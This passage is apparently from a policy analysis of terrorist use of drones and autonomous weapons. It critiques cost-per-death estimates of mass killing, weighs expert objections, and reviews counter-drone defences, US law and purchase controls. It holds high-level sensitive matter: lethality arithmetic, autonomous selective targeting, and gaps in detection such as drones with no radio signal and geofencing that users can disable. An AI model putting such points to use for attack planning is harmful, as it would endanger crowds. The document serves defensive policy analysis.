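He thought mass production could bring the price down to $100 a weapon. He assumed that half the weapons would succeed and doubled the cost to allow for delivery, which gives $400 a death ($100 × 2 ÷ 0.5). At that rate, 100,000 deaths would take 200,000 weapons and cost $40 million. He considered this about as cost-effective as a nuclear weapon and far cheaper to develop.

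The low price is the least important part of the argument. A rifle bullet costs far less than $400, yet nobody calls rifles weapons of mass destruction, because each one needs somebody to fire it. Autonomous weapons would differ by letting each attacker kill many more people, if they worked in large numbers with few people operating them.

### Testing the factors

The result changes a great deal with the inputs. In this table only the first row is Aguirre's, and the others use invented values.

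| Price of one weapon | Share that kill someone | Cost per death | Weapons needed for 100,000 deaths | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 50% | $400 | 200,000 | $40 million |
| $500 | 50% | $2,000 | 200,000 | $200 million |
| $500 | 25% | $4,000 | 400,000 | $400 million |
| $500 | 1% | $100,000 | 10 million | $10 billion |

Evidence from Ukraine suggests that Aguirre's figure was not absurd. *What happens when war gets automated?*, from Founders Pledge, a charity that advises wealthy donors, puts the cost of killing a Russian soldier with a drone at around $1,000. Soldiers expect drones and have some protection from them, so civilians might be easier to kill. But people still steer most of the drones in that war, and the deaths have accumulated over years. The $1,000 figure shows that killing with drones can be cheap, but not that a few people could do it on a huge scale in a day.

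The $100 price also assumes a very small machine. The World Economic Forum (2022) noted that displays of more than 3,000 drones were becoming routine at corporate events, but those drones were centrally controlled. Fully autonomous drones would have had to be fairly large at the time, though the article predicted that autonomous weapons would shrink to a few centimetres.

Aguirre's formula leaves out the cost of development. Suppose designing and testing the weapon costs $20 million (an invented figure). This adds $200 per death if there are 100,000 deaths, but $200,000 per death if there are only 100. Mass production therefore favours governments and large manufacturers, and a small group benefits only if it can get the finished weapon from one of them. Aguirre's definition similarly counts the people who use a weapon but not those who build it.

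The formula also assumes that each weapon succeeds or fails independently. If 200,000 weapons each had a one-in-two chance of success, the number of successes would then almost certainly fall between 99,000 and 101,000. Real operations are less predictable because identical machines running identical software tend to fail together, as Waymo's robotaxis did. In the extreme case, either all the weapons work or none do. The average is still 100,000 successes, but half of all attacks achieve nothing and the other half achieve 200,000, about twice the worst case if the weapons were independent.

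The number of deaths may also be lower than the number of successful weapons, because weapons that do not share information will sometimes pursue the same person. If 100,000 successful weapons chose at random among 100,000 exposed people, they would hit only about 63,000 different people. Deaths cannot exceed the number of people within reach. A sceptical reader of Aguirre's essay pointed out that small drones cannot fly far and that most city dwellers are indoors or in vehicles at any given moment, so the number exposed would be much smaller than a city's population.

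The same reader thought the attack would raise the alarm almost at once and that people would take shelter. Aguirre's arithmetic has no term for this. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the first thousand weapons kill 500 people and that each further thousand kills 10 per cent fewer than the one before, because more people have found cover. The total is then

*500 + 450 + 405 + … = 500 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 5,000*

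and no number of additional weapons can push it higher. Five thousand deaths would still be a catastrophic attack, nearly twice as deadly as 11 September 2001, but it is a twentieth of what the simple multiplication predicts.

Aguirre replied that this analysis was highly speculative and assumed that defences would improve while weapons did not. That is fair, since nobody knows how quickly people would react, but his own estimate implicitly assumes that they would not react at all, which is less plausible. More importantly for terrorism, he also conceded that, for weapons that kill a thousand people or more, he thought small states making or buying them were a far greater risk than a terrorist organisation.

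### Scharre's four assumptions

Paul Scharre, who had led the working group behind the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, answered the film within weeks. In CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), published by the Washington think tank where he works, he called it "very much science fiction". Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* quotes the core of his objection, which is that the film depends on four assumptions:

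1. Governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones for use as weapons of mass destruction.
2. No effective defences against them exist.
3. Governments cannot keep military weapons out of terrorists' hands.
4. Terrorists can launch large, coordinated attacks.

Scharre thought it was already too late to stop terrorists from turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons. In a further reply, posted by CNAS (2018), he said that he and the film's defenders agreed about what was technically feasible but disagreed about how institutions would respond. In *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*, Scharre (2018) predicted that non-state groups would carry out larger drone attacks, with more autonomy and eventually swarming, but thought these attacks were unlikely to reach the scale of mass destruction.

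The assumption about mass production looks much stronger than it did in 2017. By late 2024 Ukraine could make four million drones a year, and Undark's *The Technology for Autonomous Weapons Exists. What Now?* (2024) reported that the American company Anduril planned a factory to mass-produce autonomous weapons. But armies want these drones for fighting other armies, and according to Undark a person still directed the Ukrainian drones that could target people. Founders Pledge mentions early reports of a newer Ukrainian drone that locks on to soldiers' faces and fires. If those reports are right, the film's central device exists in some form, though nobody is known to have made it in the numbers the film shows.

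Leakage to armed groups has also become more plausible. But Scharre's wording does not quite cover deliberate transfers by governments, such as Iran's supply of drones to the Houthis and Hezbollah and Ukraine's reported shipment to Syrian rebels. Aguirre's example also needs 200,000 weapons, more than a thousand times the roughly 150 drones reportedly sent to Syria.

The evidence on defences is mixed. Scharre said that something as simple as chicken wire could defeat the drones in the film. Kallenborn cites a count of 537 counter-drone systems on the market but considers the effectiveness of many of them uncertain. Even an effective system protects people only once someone has bought it and put it in the right place. Later evidence has weakened the idea that nothing works against drones, but it has not shown that ordinary streets are protected.

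The assumption that terrorists can coordinate a huge attack has gained the least support. Islamic State at its height had about a dozen drones over Mosul at once, and even Ukraine's security service used only 117 in Operation Spiderweb. The DARPA exercise suggests that autonomy lets one trained person direct about a hundred machines. There is no evidence either way about coordinating between a hundred and 200,000 machines.

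All four assumptions have to hold for the film's scenario, but they are not independent. A government that makes millions of autonomous drones will find it harder to keep track of them, and one that designs them to coordinate themselves has already solved the terrorists' hardest problem. Multiplying the assumptions' individual probabilities would therefore make the scenario look less likely than it is.

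Scharre's objection also concerns mass destruction, and much of it applies less to smaller attacks. An attack that kills forty people does not require an industrial supply of tiny drones or weapons leaked from an arsenal.

### When a swarm counts as a weapon of mass destruction

In a study for Air University, the US Air Force's centre for military education, Kallenborn asked whether these weapons fit the term "weapon of mass destruction". The American government alone has used about twenty definitions of it. Some list types of weapon, usually nuclear, chemical and biological, but provide no basis for including or excluding new ones. Others go by the number of deaths, which would include large conventional bombs and even the airliners of 11 September 2001. Aguirre's definition is also too broad, because it would include the truck that one driver used to kill 86 people in Nice, which few would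 call a weapon of mass destruction.

Kallenborn instead asked why people treat weapons of mass destruction as a separate class, and found three reasons: they do enormous harm, they cannot spare civilians, and they injure in unusual ways, such as by disease or radiation. Drone swarms could in principle do enormous harm, since a swarm can always be made bigger, although he judged them less lethal than traditional weapons of mass destruction. They do not injure in unusual ways, because drones carry ordinary arms. Whether they can spare civilians depends on who chooses the targets. If people do, a swarm is no worse in this respect than other long-range weapons. An armed, fully autonomous swarm cannot reliably tell a soldier from a farmer with a rifle, and Kallenborn concluded that swarms of this kind do count as weapons of mass destruction.

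This conclusion matters mainly for law and policy, since it would make some treaties relevant and could affect decisions about military intervention. It is little help in estimating how many people an attack would kill, because the study had no true swarm attack to examine and assessed potential harm using an imagined swarm of 10,000 heavily armed drones. Kallenborn identified the software needed to coordinate so many drones as the main limit on a swarm's size. He expected that only advanced militaries would build sophisticated swarms in the near term, but that non-state groups could later build basic ones.

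The study then compared swarms with other weapons of mass destruction across the uses that governments and terrorists have for such weapons. It rated swarms highly for killing large numbers of unprotected people, because civilians have no air defences. They rated poorly as a deterrent, which has to be reliable, because an enemy with many ways to stop a swarm may not believe the threat. Large swarms are also conspicuous, which gives people some warning, although Kallenborn noted that terrorists might welcome the attention.

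A weapon's value as a deterrent affects how many are available to terrorists. Governments that find swarms useless for deterrence have less reason to stockpile the kind designed to kill civilians. If they build fewer, terrorists have fewer to steal or receive.

### The claim that no new technology is needed

Unlike Kallenborn, Felix Choussat (2026), a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, argues that massed drones would be a good deterrent for small states. He reasons that chemical weapons are hard to spread over a whole city and biological weapons could rebound on their user, whereas a swarm could besiege a city without spreading beyond it. The two views are closer than they appear, because Kallenborn was comparing swarms mainly with nuclear weapons and Choussat compares them with everything else. A government that cannot get nuclear weapons might settle for an unreliable deterrent.

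Choussat argues that killing civilians indiscriminately is much easier for a machine than finding a camouflaged tank. He thinks ethics and the military's other priorities hold such weapons back more than any basic engineering problem. He expects cheap swarms of thousands or even millions to become available to everyone eventually. He doesn't think it matters whether that takes five years or fifteen, because controls on their spread work only if governments adopt them beforehand.

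By his figures, three-quarters of the drones made today never reach a target. At his price of $500 a drone, each one that does costs $2,000, not counting the cost of pilots. He expects autonomy to remove many of the weaknesses that defenders now exploit, and he may be right. But a project with "no fundamental engineering problem" can still be too expensive or too difficult for a group of ten people.

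Some readers of the essay raised this objection. One argued that the engineering was possible but would take repeated trials, and that terrorist groups have few first-rate engineers and are watched by intelligence services. Large organisations such as Hezbollah might manage it, but they leak secrets and have territory and leaders that an enemy can strike in return. Another reader asked why anyone who just wanted to kill strangers would use drones when a rifle or a truck is much simpler, and thought drones were better suited to assassinating prominent people.

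Choussat accepted that armies, not terrorists, would develop such weapons first. He expected the price to collapse, after which smugglers and friendly governments would pass them on to terrorists, much as long-range attack drones reached the Houthis. This is the most persuasive version of his case, because it does not require terrorists to invent anything. It also makes the danger depend on what governments build and export. His forecast that everyone would be able to get such weapons is much weaker. Long-range drones have spread to groups with state backing, but there is little sign that small cells have obtained them.

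### The substitution test

The reader who asked about rifles and trucks was applying a test that security analysts have used for years. Attackers who want to kill as many people as possible will choose the deadliest means they can manage. A new weapon therefore raises the severity of their attacks only if it beats the best one they already have:

*severity afterwards = the larger of (deaths with the best existing means) and (deaths with the new one)*

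If a group could kill 40 people with its usual methods and 30 with drones, drones would not make its attacks deadlier.

DefenceTalk's *Evaluating Novel Threats to the Homeland* (2008) describes a 2008 RAND study that compared drones and cruise missiles with suicide vests, car bombs and mortars for several types of attack, from the attacker's point of view. RAND's analysts concluded that drones and cruise missiles were a "niche threat". According to SpaceNews, they reasoned that these weapons were attractive for getting past defences and striking several places at once rather than for their firepower, and that most adversaries would prefer cheaper means because the United States had plenty of poorly defended targets. Shephard Media's *Threat of armed UAV proliferation questioned* reports that a later RAND paper found armed drones "rarely transformative" because other weapons could do much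 of what they do.

The 2008 reasoning is out of date on price, because drones were expensive then and an armed group can now buy one for a few hundred dollars. The reasoning is still right that poorly defended places are common and that an attacker can reach most of them with a vehicle or a gun.

*Emerging Threats and Security Planning* (Jackson and Frelinger, 2009) applies this idea to security planning. It suggests that officials first ask whether existing security work already covers a new threat, then rank the remaining threats by how easily attackers could carry them out. This keeps planners from chasing every new scenario at once. But a threat can stay in the "niche" category out of habit after the facts have changed, so planners need to repeat the comparison every few years.

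The test covers only severity. A drone that kills fewer people than a truck could still raise the attempt rate by appealing to attackers who want to survive. The test's result also depends on other defences. If barriers reduce the toll of the deadliest existing method from 40 deaths to 20, a drone attack that kills 30 becomes the deadliest option, and the barriers save 10 lives per attack instead of 20.

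The result of the test also depends on the scale of the attack. For attacks that kill tens of people, drones are feasible but seldom better than what attackers already have. For attacks that kill thousands, drones would be far better than a truck or a rifle if they worked, but Scharre's doubts about supply and coordination apply fully at that scale. The worrying case is a group that gets finished autonomous weapons from a government and attacks people it could not otherwise reach, because both objections are weaker there.

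Drones could in principle also carry chemical, biological or radioactive material, as Aguirre and others mention. The main difficulty would be obtaining the material. Fishman (2026), in *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism*, points out that biological weapons have to be made and stored as well as distributed. A drone would help with distribution at most. Kallenborn adds that a drone does not change the nature of the material, and that wind and temperature make chemical and biological attacks unreliable. The severity of such an attack would therefore depend mostly on what material the group had acquired.

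### Selective killing

Brian Fishman, who used to run Facebook's work against terrorist groups, thinks the focus on mass destruction is misplaced. He expects the larger change to come from weapons that let small groups kill particular people, or particular kinds of people, from a distance. Many terrorist groups carefully limit their violence rather than kill as many people as they can, because they hope a well-chosen attack will have political effects out of proportion to its size.

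Armies hesitate to let software choose targets because it makes mistakes, and killing the wrong people has legal and political consequences. Fishman argues that terrorists care less about this, so freely available AI models that no army would trust may be good enough for them. He compares this to programming, where AI has enabled people with no training to build software: "Raising the capability floor is as revolutionary as blowing away the ceiling." He expects such attacks within a few years. Fishman discloses that he co-founded a company that sells safety tools to AI developers, which gives him a commercial interest, but his argument does not rely on private information.

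Aguirre also argues that people who would shrink from killing a random crowd may find it easier to attack a group they have convinced themselves deserves to die. He lists ethnicity, language, clothing and individual identity as possible ways to select targets. Kallenborn fears that especially brutal governments could use swarms for genocide for the same reason. His finding that autonomous swarms are indiscriminate is compatible with this fear, because software can sort people by appearance without being able to judge whether a particular person is a lawful target.

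A weapon that selects people by type would not be very precise. Suppose its software looks for a group that makes up 5 per cent of a crowd, and correctly classifies 90 per cent of both members and non-members. Among 1,000 people, it would select 45 of the group's 50 members and 95 of the 950 others, so about two-thirds of the people selected would be outsiders. A weapon that looks for one known individual in a small gathering would make fewer such mistakes.

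Claims that many small weapons can kill on a mass scale are still mostly predictions. The forecasting site Metaculus asked whether an autonomous weapon would assassinate somebody by 2025, and the question resolved as "no", according to Founders Pledge. Founders Pledge also reports a newer Metaculus forecast of a 75 per cent chance that such weapons will kill more than 50 people outside military conflict before 2035. As Founders Pledge words the forecast, the deaths could come from several small attacks, and a government could be responsible for them. Even if the forecast proves right, it would support an expectation of tens of deaths but would not be evidence that such weapons can kill thousands.

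The number of deaths is also a poor measure of the effects of selective killing. Someone who killed one judge a month would kill twelve people in a year, fewer than died in the New Orleans truck attack, but might well stop the courts from trying the killer's allies.

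## Protecting events and buildings from drones

Stadiums can search bags and block roads, but they need counter-drone systems to stop drones. These systems matter most against attacks that would kill tens of people, since those are the attacks drones can plausibly carry out now. How much they lower the risk depends on how many places have them and how well they work.

### The defender's sequence

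Defenders have to detect a drone, identify it, decide whether it is a threat, stop it if it is, and deal with whatever falls.

Defenders detect drones with radar, radio sensors and cameras. Most registered drones in the United States have to broadcast Remote ID, a kind of electronic licence plate that can lead officers to the pilot. Defenders also need to know what normally flies over the site, so that they don't mistake a delivery drone on its usual route for an intruder. A report covered in Route Fifty's *How public safety agencies can tap drones to protect major events* (2026) advises most state and local agencies to start with inexpensive Remote ID and radio sensors.

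Identification means finding out what the drone is, what it may be carrying and who is flying it. When a drone is detected at a National Football League (NFL) game, a stadium camera automatically turns towards it. Cathy Lanier, the league's head of security, described this system to the Police Executive Research Forum (PERF), a policing think tank, in May 2026, and gave much of the credit for the league's results to teams on the ground who find the pilot (PERF, *American police leaders discuss the threat of malicious drones*, 2026).

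Officers have little time to judge whether a drone is hostile. Officials at the 2026 football World Cup reckoned they had about 90 seconds from detection, according to *Playbook or Rental* (2026), a commentary from CSIS, a Washington think tank. The judgement is also difficult because nearly all unauthorised drones are harmless. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one unauthorised drone in 10,000 is hostile and that officers judge 99 per cent of drones correctly. Out of 10,000 drones, they will probably identify the hostile one, but they will also mistake about 100 harmless ones for hostile. A drone they judge hostile therefore has only about a 1 per cent chance of being so.

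It may still be right to stop a drone that is probably harmless. If stopping a hostile drone saves four lives on average, stopping one with a 1 per cent chance of being hostile saves an average of 0.04 lives. That is worth doing if it kills fewer than one bystander per 25 attempts on average. This condition is easy to meet over an empty car park but may not be over a packed stand.

The FBI treats electronic and physical force as a last resort, according to Autonomy Global's *FIFA’s World Cup Will Be America’s Biggest Counter‑UAS Stress Test*. If a team reaches the pilot in time, it can tell him to land. Otherwise, defenders can take over the drone's radio link and land it where they choose, jam the link, catch the drone in a net or destroy it. Jamming is hard to use at a stadium because medics and stewards depend on the same crowded airwaves, and defenders can't control where a jammed drone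 comes down. Destroying the drone scatters debris over the people below. CSIS notes that the only physical interceptor publicly chosen for the World Cup fires a tethered net and tows the drone away intact.

Even an unarmed drone is dangerous when it falls. sUAS News' *Drone as first responder* (2026) reports that a New York police drone malfunctioned and fell near a World Cup fan zone in Brooklyn, and that its battery caught fire on the pavement. A hostile drone might also carry explosives, so defenders who bring one down need a clear area for it to land in, with bomb disposal officers, firefighters and medics nearby. They also need a plan for the crowd, because a badly handled alarm could hurt more people than the drone would have. The Center for Internet Security's *From the Ground to the Air* (2026) warns that unauthorised flights can cause evacuations and panic even when the drone is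 not a weapon.

### What changes when the drone flies itself

A remote-controlled drone and its pilot exchange radio signals, which defenders can use to detect the drone, find the pilot or interrupt the flight. A drone that navigates on its own does not need this radio link. After visits to Ukraine, Chuck Wexler, who directs the Police Executive Research Forum, observed that some AI-guided drones emit little or no signal to intercept (SmarterArticles, *AI Drones and Police Warnings*, 2026).

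If a drone flies without a pilot or a radio link, defenders have to detect the drone itself with radar, cameras or microphones, and stop it physically. Radar is more expensive than a simple radio receiver. Stopping the drone is also more hazardous over a crowd, because the gentlest methods depend on a pilot or a radio link. Autonomy can therefore make a stadium harder to protect even if defenders detect every drone.

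Radio methods will remain useful for the great majority of flights, which are by hobbyists with ordinary drones. Dealing with those flights quickly leaves more time for the others.

Buildings are generally easier to protect than events. The people inside have a roof over them, and the owners have years to learn what normally flies past. Nets also work no matter how a drone is guided. In Kharkiv, a Ukrainian city 25 miles from the Russian border, nets now surround many public areas, according to PERF. American regulators have proposed letting the operators of power plants and other critical infrastructure petition for limits on drone flights overhead, according to Reuters' *US agencies have seized more than 700 drones near World Cup sites*. Such limits would keep most law-abiding pilots away, so any drone that did appear would be more suspicious, but they would not deter someone planning an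 attack.

### Who may act

Until December 2025, an American police officer who brought down a drone over a football match risked breaking federal law. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026), federal law prohibits destroying or seizing an aircraft, and a drone may count as one. Intercepting its signals may be wiretapping, taking control of it may be computer fraud, and other laws protect communications from jamming.

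In 2018 Congress gave the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security relief from these laws so that they could protect certain facilities, but they could not meet the demand. Between 2018 and mid-2026, according to CSIS, stadiums and other venues asked for federal counter-drone help 121,000 times and received it 77 times, or about once in every 1,600 requests.

The Safer Skies Act, which Congress passed in December 2025, extended the powers to state and local police and prison officers, provided they complete federal training. It also let the federal departments act more widely to enforce the law and protect the public. The detailed rules took effect on 1 July 2026, during the World Cup and before the public could comment. Until then, trained local officers at the tournament worked as temporary federal officers under federal supervision.

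Under the rules, an officer who passes a free online course may detect and track drones and warn their pilots. To disable, seize or destroy a drone, he must complete a two-week residential course in Alabama. Even then, he may act only against a threat he judges credible, and his response must be proportionate. His agency may use only equipment on a federal list and needs a signed plan for each operation, although prisons and other sites with continuous operations can get a standing plan that lasts up to a year. The agency must tell the Federal Aviation Administration within five minutes of activating a system to stop drones, and report to the FBI's training centre within 48 hours of stopping or confiscating a drone.

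The legal power to counter drones has spread much faster than the ability to use it. By 1 July the FBI's school had trained 61 officers from 46 agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service. In May its classes had at most 16 students. Running classes of that size back to back would train about 400 officers a year. At that rate, training one officer in each of the roughly 18,000 US police agencies would take more than 40 years, though most agencies will never need one and trained officers may help neighbouring forces.

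Federal money for counter-drone equipment arrived faster than training. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Celebrates Successful Counter-Drone Efforts* (2026) describes a $500 million grant for state and local equipment, with the first $250 million going to World Cup hosts. The second year's money is open to every state. CSIS notes that the hosts' grant runs until September 2028 and does not cover upkeep after that, so some cities may let their new defences lapse.

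Europe has no single equivalent of the Safer Skies Act. In Britain, the Air Traffic Management and Unmanned Aircraft Act 2021 lets police order a person to land a drone and, in some circumstances, search people and vehicles for one. Jamming is normally an offence, so officers need high-level authorisation under the Police Act 1997 before they interfere with a drone's signals. The European Union has common rules on building and flying drones, but policing is a national matter, so each country decides who may bring one down. In October 2025, after drone sightings had closed Munich airport, the German cabinet approved a bill to let the federal police shoot drones down.

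### An exercise, a tournament and a police report

In October 2025, officials from several agencies spent three hours in Grand Forks, North Dakota, responding to a simulated drone attack. Unmanned Airspace's *Simulated drone swarm attack reveals gaps in C-UAS detection and mitigation* (2025) describes the scenario, in which drones killed people leaving a university hockey game while others attacked the electricity grid and a nearby air base. The participants received vague warnings and then reports of the attack. They then had to manage the recovery without knowing whether more drones were coming.

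The exercise's organisers, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, concluded that everything depends on detection. Without it, officials could not tell whether a reported sighting was a drone. They had no map of normal air traffic and too few resources, and they were unsure which kinds of detection the law allowed. The exercise is good evidence of that uncertainty, but no evidence of how likely such an attack is or how many people it would kill, because the scenario fixed both in advance. The Safer Skies Act has since dealt with some of the legal problems.

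The World Cup in June and July 2026 tested the defences on real drones. By early July, the authorities had detected 1,139 drones near stadiums and other tournament sites in the United States, stopped more than 300 without force and seized more than 500, according to DroneDJ's *1,100 drones challenge FIFA World Cup security, 500 already seized* (2026). FOX 5 Atlanta's *Federal agents target unauthorized drones flying over FIFA World Cup venues* reports later totals of nearly 1,600 drones detected and over 700 seized, which is fewer than half.

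None of the seized drones is known to have been a weapon. A week into the tournament, law enforcement sources told the Miami Herald that the pilots cited so far were hobbyists who did not seem to intend harm. In Atlanta, agents seized 95 drones and arrested one operator, while the other operators received tickets, according to CBS News' *Nearly 100 drones seized during Atlanta's FIFA World Cup events*.

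The 700 seized drones were not a random sample of those flying near the venues. Agents relied on Remote ID to locate pilots, and someone planning a murder has good reason not to broadcast his position. Finding no weapons in a random sample of that size would make it unlikely that more than about one in 230 drones was armed, but this sample doesn't support that conclusion. The seizures show that the authorities can find many careless pilots, but they are much weaker evidence about attackers, because as far as anyone knows none came.

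They are also weak evidence that defenders can stop a drone in flight. Kash Patel, the FBI's director, said his agency "took down" over 700 drones, but in Atlanta the teams tracked operators on the ground and confiscated their equipment. The number of drones intercepted over crowds is not public.

In September 2026 the Police Executive Research Forum published *A Clear and Present Danger*, a report on the malicious use of drones. According to SmarterArticles, the report draws on a meeting of about 150 police chiefs, federal officials and company representatives, and on questionnaires from 269 law enforcement agencies. Those agencies make up about 1.5 per cent of US police agencies, so the survey is limited evidence of how well prepared the rest are.

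New York's police logged about 23,000 illicit drone flights a month, and the NFL counted 2,800 incursions around its stadiums during the 2025 season. The New York figure partly reflects the city's ban on nearly all take-offs without a permit, so it includes harmless flights, such as those by people photographing a sunset from their roof. The NFL's count rose from about a dozen in 2017 to 2,845 in 2023, according to CSIS, but part of that rise probably reflects better detection, which the league has required at every stadium since 2021. The count barely changed between 2023 and 2025.

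### Guarding a few places or all of them

The World Cup gives a rough idea of what protection costs. The $250 million for the hosts was about $3.2 million for each of the 78 American matches, although it also covered fan festivals and bought equipment that will last for years. Missouri received $14.2 million. In Kansas City, which hosted the state's matches, the FBI had detected 22 drones and seized 16 about a week into the tournament, according to Small Wars Journal's *Counter-UAS Operations at the World Cup* (2026).

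No country could spend that much on every market, church and school sports day. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 10,000 crowded places and guarding each one costs $1 million a year. Without guards, one drone attack a year kills 20 people at one of the 100 most prominent places, and another kills 10 people at a less prominent one. Guards stop 80 per cent of attacks on the places they protect.

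| What the country guards | What attackers do | Cost per year | Deaths per year | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Attack as before | $0 | 30 | – |
| The top 100 places | Attack as before | $100 million | 14 | $6.3 million |
| The top 100 places | All go to ordinary places and kill 10 each time | $100 million | 20 | $10 million |
| The top 100 places | All go to ordinary places, and the displaced attack still kills 20 | $100 million | 30 | No lives saved |
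| All 10,000 places | Attack as before | $10 billion | 6 | $417 million |

Guarding every place saves the most lives but is very poor value for money. If attackers do not switch targets, protecting the other 9,900 places saves eight more people a year for an extra $9.9 billion, or over $1.2 billion per life saved.

If attackers switch to unguarded places, guarding a few places does less good, but it still helps unless the attackers find a target just as deadly. Guards are therefore most valuable where an attack would be much worse than at the attackers' next-best target, and these places are not always the most famous. For example, guarding the only large arena in a region is better than guarding one of four similar stadiums that are close together, unless the country can protect all four.

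Attackers can also change weapons. If the country guarded all 10,000 places against drones and both attackers switched to trucks that killed 15 people each, the death toll would again be 30 and the $10 billion would have saved nobody. Nobody can say how often counter-drone equipment diverts attackers to other targets or weapons, because no terrorist is publicly known to have carried out a drone attack on an American crowd.

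For the same reason, two attacks a year is far too high an estimate for any Western country today. The record of the past ten years, as calculated earlier, makes a rate above about 0.3 fatal drone attacks a year unlikely for the whole of the West. At that rate, even the most favorable row of the table gives a cost of about $42 million per life saved.

Other benefits make counter-drone protection somewhat more worthwhile. A mobile team can protect a different event every weekend, which spreads its cost across many places. The equipment also helps prevent collisions and disruption. In DefenseScoop's *One year in, America's counter-drone task force* (2026), Steve Willoughby of the Department of Homeland Security says a single drone on an active runway can do millions of dollars of economic damage.

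### Privacy, lawful flights and exaggerated fears

Equipment used to detect hostile drones also records harmless ones. The same DefenseScoop article reports that American officials are working towards a national counter-drone surveillance network. Such a network could collect the movements of journalists, surveyors and hobbyists nationwide. Some sensors also read the signals between a drone and its pilot.

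The July rules address part of this concern. Each agency needs a written policy on how it notifies the public and how it handles, keeps and shares data. Agencies may not use their powers "solely" to monitor or disrupt people exercising First Amendment rights, such as free speech and peaceful protest. The word "solely" leaves them a good deal of discretion, because a police force that grounded a reporter's drone at a demonstration could probably cite a safety reason as well. The government has asked for comments on how long agencies should keep data, so this part of the rules may still change.

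Protecting events from drones also restricts people who fly lawfully. On match days during the World Cup, the no-fly zone around each stadium had a radius of three nautical miles and covered about 97 square kilometres. A roofer who inspected houses by drone inside the zone had to wait or get permission from air traffic controllers. Jamming can also affect people who aren't flying drones, including emergency services on nearby frequencies. Defenders reply that the zones are temporary and that the rules on approved equipment and notice to aviation authorities are meant to prevent such accidents. After stopping or confiscating a drone, an agency must file a report that includes any unintended consequences. It must also submit data on all its operations every six months. If the government publishes those reports, outsiders will be able to judge how often the precautions fail.

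Some critics think the threat is exaggerated. SmarterArticles makes this case well, drawing largely on the police report itself. The report acknowledges that the United States has not had even the small drone attacks that have injured people elsewhere. In it, Micheal Torphy of the FBI says that about 99.5 per cent of the pilots his colleagues encounter are merely "careless and clueless". Motorola Solutions, which sells equipment to police forces, supports the series in which the report appeared. Warnings like this can also teach people to panic at a harmless toy drone.

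Wexler replies that nobody should "mistake the absence of an attack for the absence of a threat". That is true, and the alleged plot against the White House fight and the armed drone at Leipzig are reasons to take the warning seriously. But the same argument could be used to justify spending any sum on any danger. Incursion counts measure how many people break flying rules, not how many want to kill, so they do not settle how serious the threat is. They do show how much harmless traffic could hide a hostile drone, which is a reason to sort that traffic more quickly.

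Some precautions make sense even if an attack is very unlikely. The police leaders who met in May recommended putting one person in charge of drone matters, keeping in touch with the local FBI office and recording incidents in a standard way. The organisers of the North Dakota exercise wanted drones to be part of ordinary security planning. If stadium staff know who makes decisions and how to move the crowd safely, they will also cope better with a fire or a truck attack.

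## Controls on purchase, design and weapons transfers

A rule that binds the companies that make and sell drones applies everywhere at once, whereas counter-drone equipment at a stadium protects only that stadium. But the rule also burdens every hobbyist and roofer who buys a drone, so it is justified only if it hinders the rare buyer who wants to kill.

### Registration and broadcast identification

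Registration gives the authorities a record of who operates a drone, and broadcast identification transmits the drone's identity and position while it flies. Governments use both mainly to lower the success rate, because police who know who is flying a drone may reach the operator in time to stop the attack. Both measures may also lower the attempt rate slightly by deterring people who hope to get away.

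*The ungoverned sky* (Paterson and Khalil, 2026), a policy brief for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, reports that the European Union began requiring many drones to broadcast identification in 2024 and that Japan requires it above 100 grams. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Drone and Counter Drone Security* (2026) would extend the European rules to smaller drones. According to Unmanned Airspace, the Commission planned to propose by the third quarter of 2026 that operators of drones above 100 grams must register and that the drones must broadcast identification. It also wanted to prevent take-off until the operator has entered an identification number. DroneXL (2026) says the 100-gram threshold covers virtually every consumer drone. Owners of small camera drones would have more paperwork and would lose some privacy.

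In return, defenders would have fewer drones to assess. Paterson and Khalil argue that if nearly all lawful drones identify themselves, guards can treat a silent one near a sensitive site as potentially hostile. The earlier invented example, in which one unauthorised drone in 10,000 is hostile and officers judge 99 per cent correctly, illustrates how much this could help. Suppose the hostile drone is silent and officers need to judge only silent drones.

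| Harmless drones that broadcast | Silent harmless drones | Harmless drones judged hostile | Chance that a drone judged hostile really is |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9,999 | 100 | 1% |
| 70% | 3,000 | 30 | 3% |
| 95% | 500 | 5 | 17% |
| 99% | 100 | 1 | 50% |

Most of the benefit comes from the last few per cent of compliance, so a modest number of old or home-made drones can remove much of it. This favours building the broadcast into the drone over relying on owners to switch it on. An attacker who does not expect to survive might also register his drone as the law requires, and it would then look harmless until very late.

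The evidence that identification works, from the World Cup, concerns careless pilots and not terrorists.

### Flight limits set by the maker

Geofencing is software that uses a drone's position to keep it out of closed areas, such as the airspace around an airport. It can lower the success rate of attacks only if the attackers don't tamper with it, and Paterson and Khalil note that users can disable it.

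DJI, a Chinese company with around 70 per cent of the world consumer drone market, announced in November 2025 that it would remove hard geofencing everywhere. Its drones will warn pilots about restricted areas but no longer stop them from entering. This is convenient for a surveyor who has permission to work beside a runway. It probably makes little difference to a determined attacker, but more pilots will carelessly stray into restricted areas, and defenders will have more harmless drones to distinguish from threats.

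A month later the US Federal Communications Commission put DJI on a list that bars the sale of its new products. Paterson and Khalil warn that the ban also harms public safety, because American police and rescue services depend on DJI drones.

### The Lowy Institute's proposals

Paterson and Khalil would have governments allow only drones with working identification and geofencing onto the market, rather than leave the choice to manufacturers. Customs officers would treat other drones as contraband, and distributors who sold them would face heavy penalties. The large markets would need a common standard. Otherwise manufacturers would design for the most lenient country, and buyers elsewhere would order online. Because DJI is so dominant, a standard it accepted would soon cover most new consumer drones. But attackers could still disable the features, so the controls would again mainly help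 to separate harmless traffic from the rest.

They also propose that each country set up a national unit to coordinate police, aviation regulators and intelligence services, test counter-drone equipment for use in civilian places, and share what it learns with other countries. Such a unit would help mainly once a drone is in the air.

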